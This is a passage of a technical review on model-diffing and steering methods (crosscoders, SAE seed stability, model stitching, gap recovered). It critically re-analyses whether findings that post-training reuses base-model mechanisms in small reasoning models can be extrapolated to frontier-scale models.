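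A larger model probably has more features to represent, so a dictionary of the same size covers less of it. More of the exclusive features would then merge or disappear, and the share of common features would rise with model size even if fine-tuning had added just as much as in a smaller model. Some designs set the share in advance instead of measuring it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary, for example 5%, for exclusive features before training.

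### SAE features change with the random seed

Instead of training one crosscoder, researchers can train a separate SAE on each model and look for matching features. However, even two SAEs trained on the *same* model can learn many different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and one for writing it back. A pair counted as a match if the cosine similarity between the two features was at least 0.7 for both directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Only 42% of features matched. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

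Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation based on 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. But the unstable features from each run occupied much the same region of activation space. SAEs can split the same region into different features, just as two maps of the same ground can use different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest.

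Removing the unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. A failure to match is therefore more worrying when the feature has a large effect on behaviour.

The match between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds is roughly a ceiling for the match between two models. Suppose that SAEs trained separately on a base model and its fine-tuned version match 38% of features for a small model and 27% for a large one. If two seeds on the same base model match 42% for the small model and 30% for the large one, both pairs reach about 90% of their ceiling, so the lower match in the large pair doesn't show that it reuses fewer features.

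The ceiling also depends on the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that larger ones match less and ones trained for longer match more. Their Llama dictionary was four times as large as their Pythia one, so their results don't show that model size lowers the match. Gerasimov and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. At one dictionary size, 0.5% to 4.2% of features were unstable in Gemma-2 2B, depending on the layer, compared with 3.1% to 21.9% in the much smaller GPT-2.

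An SAE's reconstruction accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million.

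### Model stitching

*Model stitching* compares two models without a dictionary. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a simple mapping (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from one model's activations to another's. They then ran the first half of one model, applied the mapping to its activations, and ran the rest of the other model on the result. If the predictions stay good, the two models must arrange much of their information similarly.

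They tried this with a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. When Gemma-2 9B started the computation and Gemma-2 2B finished it, the prediction error was 8% higher than for the 2B model alone. When the 2B model started and the 9B model finished, the error was 39% higher than for the 9B model alone. Directions that made one Gemma model reply in a particular language often worked in the other, but failed for some languages. In the GPT-2 pair, features for sentence structure transferred fairly reliably, while features for particular meanings tended to transfer either well or badly.

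This is decent evidence that a larger model contains much of what a smaller relative represents. It supports part of the case for extrapolation, because fine-tuning can only reuse what a model already represents. But we can learn little from it about what else the larger model represents, because a mapping from a small model can only reach as many dimensions as the small model has.

Stitching also doesn't show what fine-tuning does with the shared features. Chen and colleagues compared models of different sizes, not models before and after fine-tuning, and trained the mappings on ordinary internet text without chat formatting. Of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma's chat version, 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is. The stitching experiments therefore left out the kind of text where fine-tuning may matter most.

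### Gap recovered

Gap recovered tests whether the base model can produce the fine-tuned behaviour when someone steers it:

gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

Researchers have applied this measure to reasoning models, for example, using accuracy on a set of problems for each term. It addresses the question more directly than a count of heads or features because it measures behaviour. But it tests only whether the base model's mechanisms are sufficient. Testing whether they are necessary requires removing the same directions from the fine-tuned model.

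The denominator is the main difficulty across sizes, since larger base models often leave less to gain. Suppose that fine-tuning works entirely by reuse in two models, and that steering activates the right mechanisms but is clumsy enough to cost 5 points of accuracy in both:

| | Base | Fine-tuned | Steered base | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 60% | 55% | 35 / 40 = 88% |
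| Large model | 80% | 90% | 85% | 5 / 10 = 50% |

The reuse and the damage are the same, but the measure falls by 38 points. The measure is also noisier in the large model, where an error of 2 points in the steered score changes the result by 20 points, compared with 5 in the small model.

The result also depends on which outputs are measured. In a related test, Minder and colleagues added crosscoder features to the base model's activations, let the chat model's later layers finish the computation, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. The features closed 59% of the gap over whole replies but 78% over roughly the first nine tokens, where the two models differ most. Because the later layers came from the chat model, this is also an easier test than steering the base model and using its own layers throughout.

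### Checks before trusting a comparison

Four checks catch most of these problems:

1. *Use random directions as a control.* Steer with random directions of the same length as the real ones, and allow the same number of attempts at finding a good layer and strength. A larger model has more layers to try, so the best of many attempts can look better by luck. For component overlap, the equivalent control is a circuit for an unrelated task. For SAE features, it is a model with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few features recurred across seeds in such a model, yet automatically written descriptions of them could still score well, so plausible descriptions are no substitute for this control.

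2. *Repeat the measurement with several seeds at every size.* Report how well two dictionaries for the same model match, and judge the match between different models against that figure. A trend smaller than the variation between seeds is not evidence of anything.

3. *Match how much of each model the dictionary covers.* *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters using the same sentences, the same relative depths and a baseline of randomly paired sentences. Its dictionaries all had about 16,000 features, which probably cover less of the largest model. It is better to choose dictionary sizes that explain a similar share of the variation in each model's activations, train them on the same number of tokens, and check that the trend survives with a second set of sizes.

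4. *Report the raw difference beside any ratio.* "35 of 40 points" and "5 of 10 points" show at once that the two gaps were unequal. For component overlap, give the number of heads in each circuit, and for a crosscoder, give the number of exclusive features as well as their share.

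## Fit a trend over model sizes and extend it

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. It measures gap recovered in the same way for nine pairs of models between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, which is enough to attempt a forecast. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the heavily revised version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

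| Training | Reasoning models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| RL | Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B | Qwen2.5 at the same four sizes |
| Distillation | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, 8B, 14B, 32B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B |
| Both | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |

The distilled models learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

### The hybrid model

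For each pair, the researchers built a *hybrid model*, in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model decides how to steer it:

1. *Sort the reasoning into categories.* They ran the reasoning model on 12,102 exam questions and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained an SAE with very few features (15 for ORZ-7B, for example), so that each feature stands for a kind of step, such as "problem decomposition" or "performing calculations".
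2. *Find where the two models differ.* The base model reads solutions that the reasoning model wrote. Wherever the base model's top guess for the next token differs from what the reasoning model wrote, the researchers record the position and its category.
3. *Train the steering.* Each category c gets one direction, V_c. A small network looks at the base model's activation h and sets the strength α, so the change to the activation is α(h, c) × V_c. Training adjusts the directions and the small network until the base model predicts the reasoning model's tokens better. The base model's own weights stay fixed.
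4. *Generate an answer.* The base model writes while the reasoning model reads along. The SAE identifies the current category from the reasoning model's activations, and the hybrid adds that category's direction to the base model's activations at a minority of tokens.

One example problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Base Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong. With steering from ORZ-32B at about 12% of tokens, the same model first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the correct answer of 17.

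Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models already have the reasoning skills and that training teaches them when to use each one. But the steering directions come from training on the reasoning model's text, so they might add new skills to the base model. The researchers reply that about 15 directions hold far too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of different problems. That rules out the directions supplying the answers, but a direction could still improve a skill as well as trigger it.

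### The controls

The first version of the paper tested which parts of the hybrid matter, using Qwen2.5-32B steered by QwQ-32B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. That version also added a general direction, trained on random stretches of reasoning, to capture features that all the reasoning shares, such as writing in the first person.

| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
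|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% | 0% |
| General direction only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General direction plus random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General direction plus categories chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Using the right directions at the right moments therefore added about 30 points of recovery. But a single direction with no information about timing produced almost two thirds of the full result, so the 91% is weaker evidence for the claim about "when" than it appears.

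The revised version has several other safeguards. The steering's training data contains no MATH500 problems. The base model gets a bare question-and-answer prompt, so the prompt doesn't encourage step-by-step reasoning. Human graders agreed closely with the language model that marked the answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers retrained the SAE for ORZ-7B with five seeds, an average of 93% of its 15 features matched between runs, far more than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a large dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

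Training the steering directions was less stable. The researchers trained three sets for every pair, picked the best using 788 separate questions, and reported only that set's results. Using separate questions keeps the final test independent of the selection, but with only one set reported, the published series has no error bars for variation between runs.

### Recovery at each size

These are the recoveries for the eight pairs with a single type of training, averaged over the benchmarks and rounded to whole percentages:

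| Parameters | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95% | – |
| 1.5B | 81% | −2% |
| 7B | 62% | – |
| 8B | – | −3% |
| 14B | – | 19% |
| 32B | 68% | 20% |

A negative figure means that steering made the base model worse.

The paper's main comparison is about 76% for RL and 11% for distillation. The 11% is correct only if QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, counts as distilled. The four purely distilled pairs average (−2 − 3 + 19 + 20) / 4 = 8.5%, so an average of 11% over five pairs implies about 20% for QwQ-32B. Including it barely affects the contrast with RL, but a trend line for distillation should leave it out because its training was mixed.

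The cleanest evidence for the contrast comes from the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, because they all share one base model. At that size, recovery was 68% for the RL model and 20% for the distilled one. The difference is even larger at 1.5 billion parameters, but there the RL model started from ordinary Qwen2.5 and the distilled one from a version specialised in mathematics.

### Fitting the two lines

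RL recovery seems to fall with size while distillation recovery rises. To extend both trends to a frontier model, one could fit a straight line to each:

recovery = a + b × log10(parameters in billions)

The logarithm makes each tenfold increase in size count as one step, so b is the change in recovery, in percentage points, per tenfold increase. The usual method, least squares, chooses the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Write x for the logarithm of the size and y for the recovery. For RL, the mean of x is 0.556 and the mean of y is 76.5:

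| Size | x | y | x − mean | y − mean | Product | (x − mean)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −0.301 | 95 | −0.857 | 18.5 | −15.86 | 0.735 |
| 1.5B | 0.176 | 81 | −0.380 | 4.5 | −1.71 | 0.145 |
| 7B | 0.845 | 62 | 0.289 | −14.5 | −4.19 | 0.083 |
| 32B | 1.505 | 68 | 0.949 | −8.5 | −8.06 | 0.900 |
| Sum | | | | | −29.82 | 1.863 |

The slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares, and the line has to pass through the two means:

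b = −29.82 / 1.863 = −16.0

a = 76.5 − (−16.0 × 0.556) = 85.4

For distillation, the means are 0.933 and 8.5:

| Size | x | y | x − mean | y − mean | Product | (x − mean)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.176 | −2 | −0.757 | −10.5 | 7.94 | 0.572 |
| 8B | 0.903 | −3 | −0.030 | −11.5 | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| 14B | 1.146 | 19 | 0.214 | 10.5 | 2.24 | 0.046 |
| 32B | 1.505 | 20 | 0.573 | 11.5 | 6.58 | 0.328 |
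| Sum (before rounding) | | | | | 17.11 | 0.947 |

b = 17.11 / 0.947 = 18.1

a = 8.5 − (18.1 × 0.933) = −8.4

The lines cross where 85.4 − 16.0x = −8.4 + 18.1x, which gives x = 93.8 / 34.1 = 2.75, or about 560 billion parameters. One trillion parameters is 1,000 billion, so x = 3:

RL: 85.4 − 16.0 × 3 = 37%

Distillation: −8.4 + 18.1 × 3 = 46%

So at a trillion parameters the lines reverse the paper's finding, and steering would recover more of what distillation added than of what RL added. The fit also looks reasonable by a common measure, since the lines account for 74% of the variation in the RL points and 64% in the distillation points.

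### Why four points support neither forecast

A *prediction interval* gives the range in which one new measurement should fall. A 95% interval for a new model at position x₀ extends this far on either side of the line:

margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − mean of x)² / S)

Here n is the number of points, S is the sum of squares from the last column of each table, and s is the typical distance of the points from the line. The multiplier t depends on how many points there are beyond the two needed to determine a line. Four points leave only two pieces of information about scatter, so t is 4.30. With many points, t would be about 2.

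The RL points miss their line by +4.8, −1.6, −9.9 and +6.7. The squares of these misses add up to 167.6, so s = √(167.6 / 2) = 9.15. At one trillion parameters:

margin = 4.30 × 9.15 × √(1 + 0.25 + 2.444² / 1.863) = 4.30 × 9.15 × 2.11 = 83 points

For distillation, the squared misses add up to 175.8, so s = 9.37:

margin = 4.30 × 9.37 × √(1 + 0.25 + 2.067² / 0.947) = 4.30 × 9.37 × 2.40 = 97 points

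| | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per tenfold increase | −16 | +18 |
| 95% interval for the slope | −45 to +13 | −23 to +60 |
| Forecast at one trillion | 37% | 46% |
| 95% prediction interval | −46% to 121% | −51% to 143% |

Both prediction intervals include everything from no recovery to complete recovery, so the data don't support either ordering over the other at one trillion parameters. The direction of each trend is also uncertain, because both intervals for the slope include zero.

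The RL forecast changes greatly when the largest model is left out of the fit. A line through the three smaller RL models predicts 43% at 32 billion parameters, where the measured value is 68%. At one trillion parameters, that line gives 0%, compared with 37% when the largest model is included. The same test on the distilled models is more accurate, predicting 17% where the measured value is 20%, but it extends the line only from 14 billion parameters, the size of the largest fitted model, to 32 billion.

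The intervals also assume that the true relationship is a straight line and that the scatter is the same at every size, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

### Problems that the intervals leave out

For RL, the slope is positive on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and negative on MATH500. The average therefore combines two opposite trends, and a different mix of easy and hard problems could change the sign of its slope.

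An ordinary fit also gives all the RL data points equal weight, although they are less reliable where the gap is small. On MATH500, the gap is 9 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 35 points at 32 billion, so one extra point of accuracy adds 11 points of recovery in the smallest model but only 3 in the largest.

The distilled series mixes different kinds of base model. One is a Llama, another is a Qwen specialised in mathematics, and only the 14B and 32B pairs start from the same general-purpose family. Between those two, recovery rises by one percentage point, from 19% to 20%, so nearly all of the upward slope comes from comparing different kinds of base model.

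The share of tokens steered also varied, from 5% to 12% in the RL pairs and from 12% to 24% in the distilled ones. In the 14B distilled pair, two categories, restating the problem and remarks about the model's own thinking, accounted for about 99% of the steered positions on MATH500. In ORZ-7B, the three most common categories accounted for only about 70%. Each pair has its own SAE and categories, so part of any trend may come from differences in the quality of the categories.

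A percentage of a gap also can't follow a straight line forever. The distillation line eventually passes 100%, where steering would make the base model better than the trained model, and the RL line eventually drops below zero. Both happen far beyond one trillion parameters, but the trends could start to bend much earlier. The last two RL points are 62% and 68%. If they mark the start of a plateau, the forecast for a frontier model is about 65%, and we can't tell from the present data whether to expect that or a steady decline to 37%.

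The method may be the largest source of uncertainty. In the first version of the paper, the 32B distilled pair recovered 82% of the gap on GSM8K and 57% on MATH500, compared with an average of about 20% in the revised version. Fitting a line to the first version's four distilled pairs gives a slope of +48 points and a forecast of 141% at one trillion parameters. One of those four figures was a judgement call. On GSM8K, the smallest reasoning model and its hybrid both scored 3 points below the base model. The formula gives −3 / −3 = 100%, but the paper listed 0%.

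One change between the versions probably matters a lot. The earlier hybrid tried several steering strengths at each step and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability, so the reasoning model directly influenced the wording. In the revised hybrid, a small network sets the strength from the base model's activations. That seems a fairer test, but several other things changed too, so this change alone can't be assumed to explain the fall.

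### Total or active parameters

Many frontier models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which have both a *total* parameter count and an *active* count, the number of parameters used for each token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has about one trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. All the base models in the series are dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter. Their total and active counts are therefore the same, so we can't tell from the data which one matters.

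| Size used for Kimi K2 | RL forecast | Distillation forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion active | 61% | 19% |
| 1 trillion total | 37% | 46% |

Kimi K2 is 31 times as large as the biggest model measured if size means total parameters, but if it means active parameters, Kimi K2 is at the edge of the measured range and the forecast needs no extrapolation. Which type of training has the higher forecast also depends on which measure of size is used.

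Active parameters determine the computation per token, which is roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter (*Inference economics of language models*, 2025). Adding experts raises the total parameter count but not this computation. Under the formulas in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), going from 1 expert to 32, with one in use at a time, makes the main layers about 22 times as large and leaves the active count unchanged.

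Which parameter count predicts performance depends on the task. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of MoE models that differed in width, number of experts and number of experts used per token. Adding experts steadily improved scores on trivia questions and on choosing plausible endings for short passages. On grade-school mathematics, more experts helped only up to a point, after which accuracy could fall even though the model kept getting better at predicting its training text. Models with more active parameters reached a better optimum. Mathematical performance also peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Applying RL afterwards did not change the pattern.

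This gives some reason to prefer active parameters when forecasting mathematical reasoning. But reuse depends on both what the base model has stored and how much it can compute at once, and storage seems to depend more on total parameters. A model with many experts might contain more mechanisms that post-training can reuse than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Until someone measures gap recovered in MoE models with different ratios of total to active parameters, a forecast should include one extrapolation over total parameters and another over active parameters.

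Whether to count the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to numbers and back, seems to matter less. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of counting parameters in small dense models, and each gave a reasonable trend for prediction error.

### When scaling trends fail to extrapolate

The idea that small models can predict large ones is credible largely because pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of size, data and compute. But gap recovered is calculated from three scores on particular tasks, and task scores are much less regular.

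Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to read. A predictable trend in one study also did not always appear in another. On a set of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved steadily, while the scores of another group's models rose and fell. The two groups used different architectures, prompt formats and numbers of answer choices. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

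Training only one model at each size can also give a false trend. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained with different random seeds can fall into separate clusters of good and bad performance. The chance of good performance may rise gradually with size, but someone who trains one model per size will see a sudden jump. If reuse behaves like this, the difference between 81% at 1.5 billion parameters and 62% at 7 billion could come from the models' random seeds.

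Even where a smooth trend exists, finding it can take a lot of data. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of larger ones. The small models were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. With 4 settings tried at each size, no trend was visible, and an accurate one emerged only with 256. The researchers then fitted trends to several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart when extended, because the loss at which they level off varied widely between samples.

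Their comparison of two model designs closely resembles the crossing lines for RL and distillation. The design that did worse at every measured size appeared to overtake the other beyond the range of the data if each curve could level off at its own value, but it never caught up if both had to level off at the same value. The researchers could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they relied on the comparison near the measured sizes. Doing the same for Venhoff and colleagues' series means trusting the contrast at 32 billion parameters and disregarding the crossing at 560 billion.

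### What a usable series would need

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how well RL improves mathematical performance. They didn't measure reuse, but their design is a good template for a study that does. They applied the same RL method to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and repeated each configuration three times. They then fitted a curve to the models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the 72B model's performance. The same type of curve also fit Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

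Their curve describes how fast a model learns from additional training:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

N is the model's size, k is its learning efficiency, K_max is the level that efficiency approaches, and N₀ is the size at which it reaches half of that level. Efficiency rises quickly among small models and gradually levels off, with diminishing gains beyond 32 billion parameters. A straight line fitted to the smaller models would have overestimated the efficiency of the larger ones.

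Fitting a line to all seven Qwen2.5 sizes would shrink the margin at one trillion parameters from 83 points to about 37, if they had the same scatter around the line as the four RL points. Halving the scatter as well would cut the margin to about 19 points, which could start to distinguish a forecast of 37% from one of 65%. The sizes should be far apart, because it is hard to estimate the slope from sizes that are close together.

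Halving the scatter would take repeated runs. The results of both post-training and steering vary with the random seed, so the researchers should repeat each several times at every model size and report all the runs instead of only the best one. Any separate clusters would then be visible, and the fit could give less weight to noisier points. The problems should be hard enough to leave a gap of at least about 20 points at every size.

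All the base models should come from one family, share the same pretraining data, and be steered by the same method. To compare RL with distillation, researchers would apply both to the same base model at each size, which the current series does only at 32 billion parameters. Testing a second family would show whether the trend is specific to the first.

The held-out test should also extrapolate as far as the real prediction does. Tan and colleagues' largest model was only 2.25 times the size of their next largest, while going from 72 billion to one trillion parameters is a fourteenfold increase. Fitting the trend to models of up to 7 billion parameters and predicting the 72B model would test a tenfold extrapolation. Researchers should choose the type of curve and the measure of size before they look at the held-out result, because with so few points some curve will always fit.

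## Ask which trends are likely to break

Even a good scale series varies only model size. Frontier models are also trained differently, often have a different architecture, and do work that no small model can do. Any of these differences could change how much post-training reuses existing mechanisms, in ways the trend line would not show.

### More reinforcement learning

Frontier developers can afford much longer RL runs than most researchers who study small models. A longer run gives training more time to rebuild the base model's mechanisms instead of just making the model use them more often.

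*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used small training runs to estimate the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would reach about 50% at one trillion parameters, but the tested sizes span only a factor of 14, and one trillion is about 1,500 times the largest of them. In the calculations of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best RL share first rises with the total budget and then falls, which is a reason to doubt the straight line. Both papers estimate the optimal share, and a developer's actual share could be quite different, especially since the first paper found that performance changes little near the optimum.

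Researchers disagree about whether RL creates new skills or draws out old ones. They mostly argue from *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the evidence that RL mainly makes a model produce solutions it could already find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small example, using 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. Its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so most of these problems were not far out of reach.

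Liu and colleagues (2025), however, ran RL for much longer and argue that it enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also cites a study that excluded lucky guesses by counting an answer only if the reasoning steps were correct too. By that test, RL did extend the base model's ability.

The outcome may depend on which problems the model is trained on. Standard RL samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces the successful ones. If every sample fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems it can't already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and proposes a curriculum, a planned progression of training material, to overcome this limit.

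Pass@k can't show whether the mechanism is new. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has only a 6% chance of solving it within 64, so a failure doesn't show that the ability is missing. RL could also teach a model to solve an entirely new problem by combining mechanisms it already had. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* cites evidence that RL-trained models could handle tasks that recombine learned skills but remained weak on "transformative" tasks.

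Conversely, the base model may be able to reach the answer even when reuse is hard to demonstrate. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that injecting one component of RL's internal effect into the base model recovered only a small fraction of the improvement. It concludes that short RL mainly draws out existing ability and that sustained RL can add modest improvements in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, based on interventions on the base version of a single RL-trained model, traces the gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions the base model would not make. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), which used a synthetic task with controlled pretraining data, describes RL as selecting, compressing and consolidating strategies.

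More RL therefore probably lowers reuse, but mainly on tasks near the limit of the base model's ability. Reuse has a good chance of persisting through a long RL run on tasks the base model already solves fairly often. For tasks it almost never solves, the evidence is mixed and comes largely from models far smaller than frontier models.

### Reasoning data before post-training

Developers increasingly add worked reasoning and chat data late in pretraining, in a stage often called *mid-training*. Suppose web text teaches a model to calculate, mid-training teaches it to check its calculations, and RL makes it check more often. Researchers will find that RL reused the checking mechanism if they compare the final model with the base model from just before RL, but that checking is new if they compare it with the model from before mid-training. Both findings are correct, but "already in the base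 model" means much less in the first case, because that base model had already been trained on worked reasoning.

The experimental design in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) could help separate the two. It splits a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL, with RL getting 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. RL takes more compute per token because the model has to generate the text as well as learn from it, so the researchers count each RL token as 5/3 mid-training tokens. Someone could measure reuse at each split, always against the checkpoint from before mid-training.

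The boundary between mid-training and RL may disappear. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixes mid-training data into the RL updates. This gave better results than separate stages on all three evaluations at small and large compute budgets, though separate stages were competitive on one evaluation at middle budgets. A frontier model trained this way might have no clear pre-fine-tuning checkpoint for researchers to compare it with.

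This difference has the most predictable effect. Measured reuse will rise as reasoning data moves into pretraining, even if the final model works exactly as it would have otherwise. The size of the effect in a particular frontier model is much harder to estimate, because outsiders rarely know which data the model was trained on or when.

### Training on other models' outputs

RL reinforces text the model wrote itself, whereas distillation also trains a model to imitate steps it would almost never take on its own. Distillation can therefore push a model further from its existing mechanisms. This fits the results of Venhoff and colleagues, who measured much lower recovery for distilled models than for RL-trained ones.

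This matters because many of the small reasoning models available for study are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The strongest model of its time cannot be distilled from a stronger one, although its developer may train it partly on outputs from earlier models. Findings from small distilled models therefore probably understate reuse in a frontier model that learned its reasoning through RL. They should be a better guide to the smaller, cheaper models that a developer distils from its largest one. These conclusions are only moderately certain because the clean comparison of RL with distillation comes from one base model and one steering method.

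### Reused parts in a reorganised process

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked inside one of these distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They studied *backtracking*, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another:

1. GPT-4o marked where backtracking occurred in 300 of the distilled model's answers.
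2. The distilled model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, both read these answers. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, then subtracted the model's average activation over a broader set of positions.
3. They added each of the two resulting directions to each model while it wrote, and measured how often it used the words "wait" and "hmm".

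The direction from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as much as its own direction did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. But neither direction produced any backtracking in the base model.

Distillation apparently took a representation the base model already had and connected it to a new behaviour. This reuses the *representation* but changes the *mechanism*, because the base model doesn't respond to the representation in the same way. A measure such as gap recovered would miss this reuse, and Venhoff and colleagues' steering recovered none of the gap for the same pair of models.

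The direction only partly explains backtracking. It was often active when the model did not backtrack, and sometimes inactive when it did. Adding random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though adding the direction had a larger effect. Ward and colleagues present the result as an existence proof from a single model.

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four base models with reasoning versions and concluded that reasoning training "globally reorganizes" internal dynamics, which sounds like the opposite of reuse. Three of the reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was QwQ-32B, which is based on Qwen2.5-32B.

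They recorded each model's activation at the end of every sentence in its reasoning and compressed it to a short list of numbers, z. They then fitted a model in which the reasoning is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state s has its own rule for how the activations change from one sentence to the next:

z_next = A_s × z + b_s + noise

A table lists the probability that the reasoning will move from one state to another. The researchers measured how far these probabilities are from random switching, where 0 means every state is equally likely to come next. They also calculated how many states each model effectively used.

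| Base model | Distance from random: base | Distance from random: reasoning | States used: base | States used: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.43 | 0.58 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

Moves between states were more structured in every reasoning model than in its counterpart. The difference was smallest at 32 billion parameters, where it was no larger than the typical variation between runs and datasets. This is weak evidence about any trend with model size, because that pair was also trained differently from the other three.

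The difference remained when the researchers looked only at problems that both models solved, and the structure largely vanished when they shuffled the sentences. But each model wrote its own text, and a distilled model writes in a more orderly, step-by-step style, which may account for some of the difference in activations.

The two accounts mostly describe different levels. Imagine a model with three kinds of step: setting up, calculating and checking. Before training it moves between them at random, with a probability of 1/3 for each, so its distance from random switching is 0. After training it continues with the same kind of step 80% of the time and moves to each of the others 10% of the time:

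distance = ½ × (|0.80 − 0.33| + |0.10 − 0.33| + |0.10 − 0.33|) = 0.47

This is a large reorganisation, but all three steps could still run on the same heads and features. Learning *when* to use each mechanism would produce this kind of change.

The accounts would conflict if the new states depended on features that the base model lacks. Harrasse and colleagues fitted the states separately for each model, so they can't tell whether a state in the reasoning model has a counterpart in the base model. Their intervention gives some support to reuse, because a base model did better on hard problems it had consistently failed when they nudged its activations towards the reasoning model's pattern of transitions. But the nudge carries information from the reasoning model, a weakness it shares with other steering experiments. The researchers suggest that RL may amplify and stabilise structure already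 in the base model, but three of their four reasoning models never went through RL.

Someone could test this more directly by having both models read the same text and fitting one shared set of states to both. For now, the claim that post-training changes the order and timing of existing steps is easier to defend for a frontier model than the claim that it leaves the computation mostly unchanged.

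### Narrow fine-tuning as a stand-in

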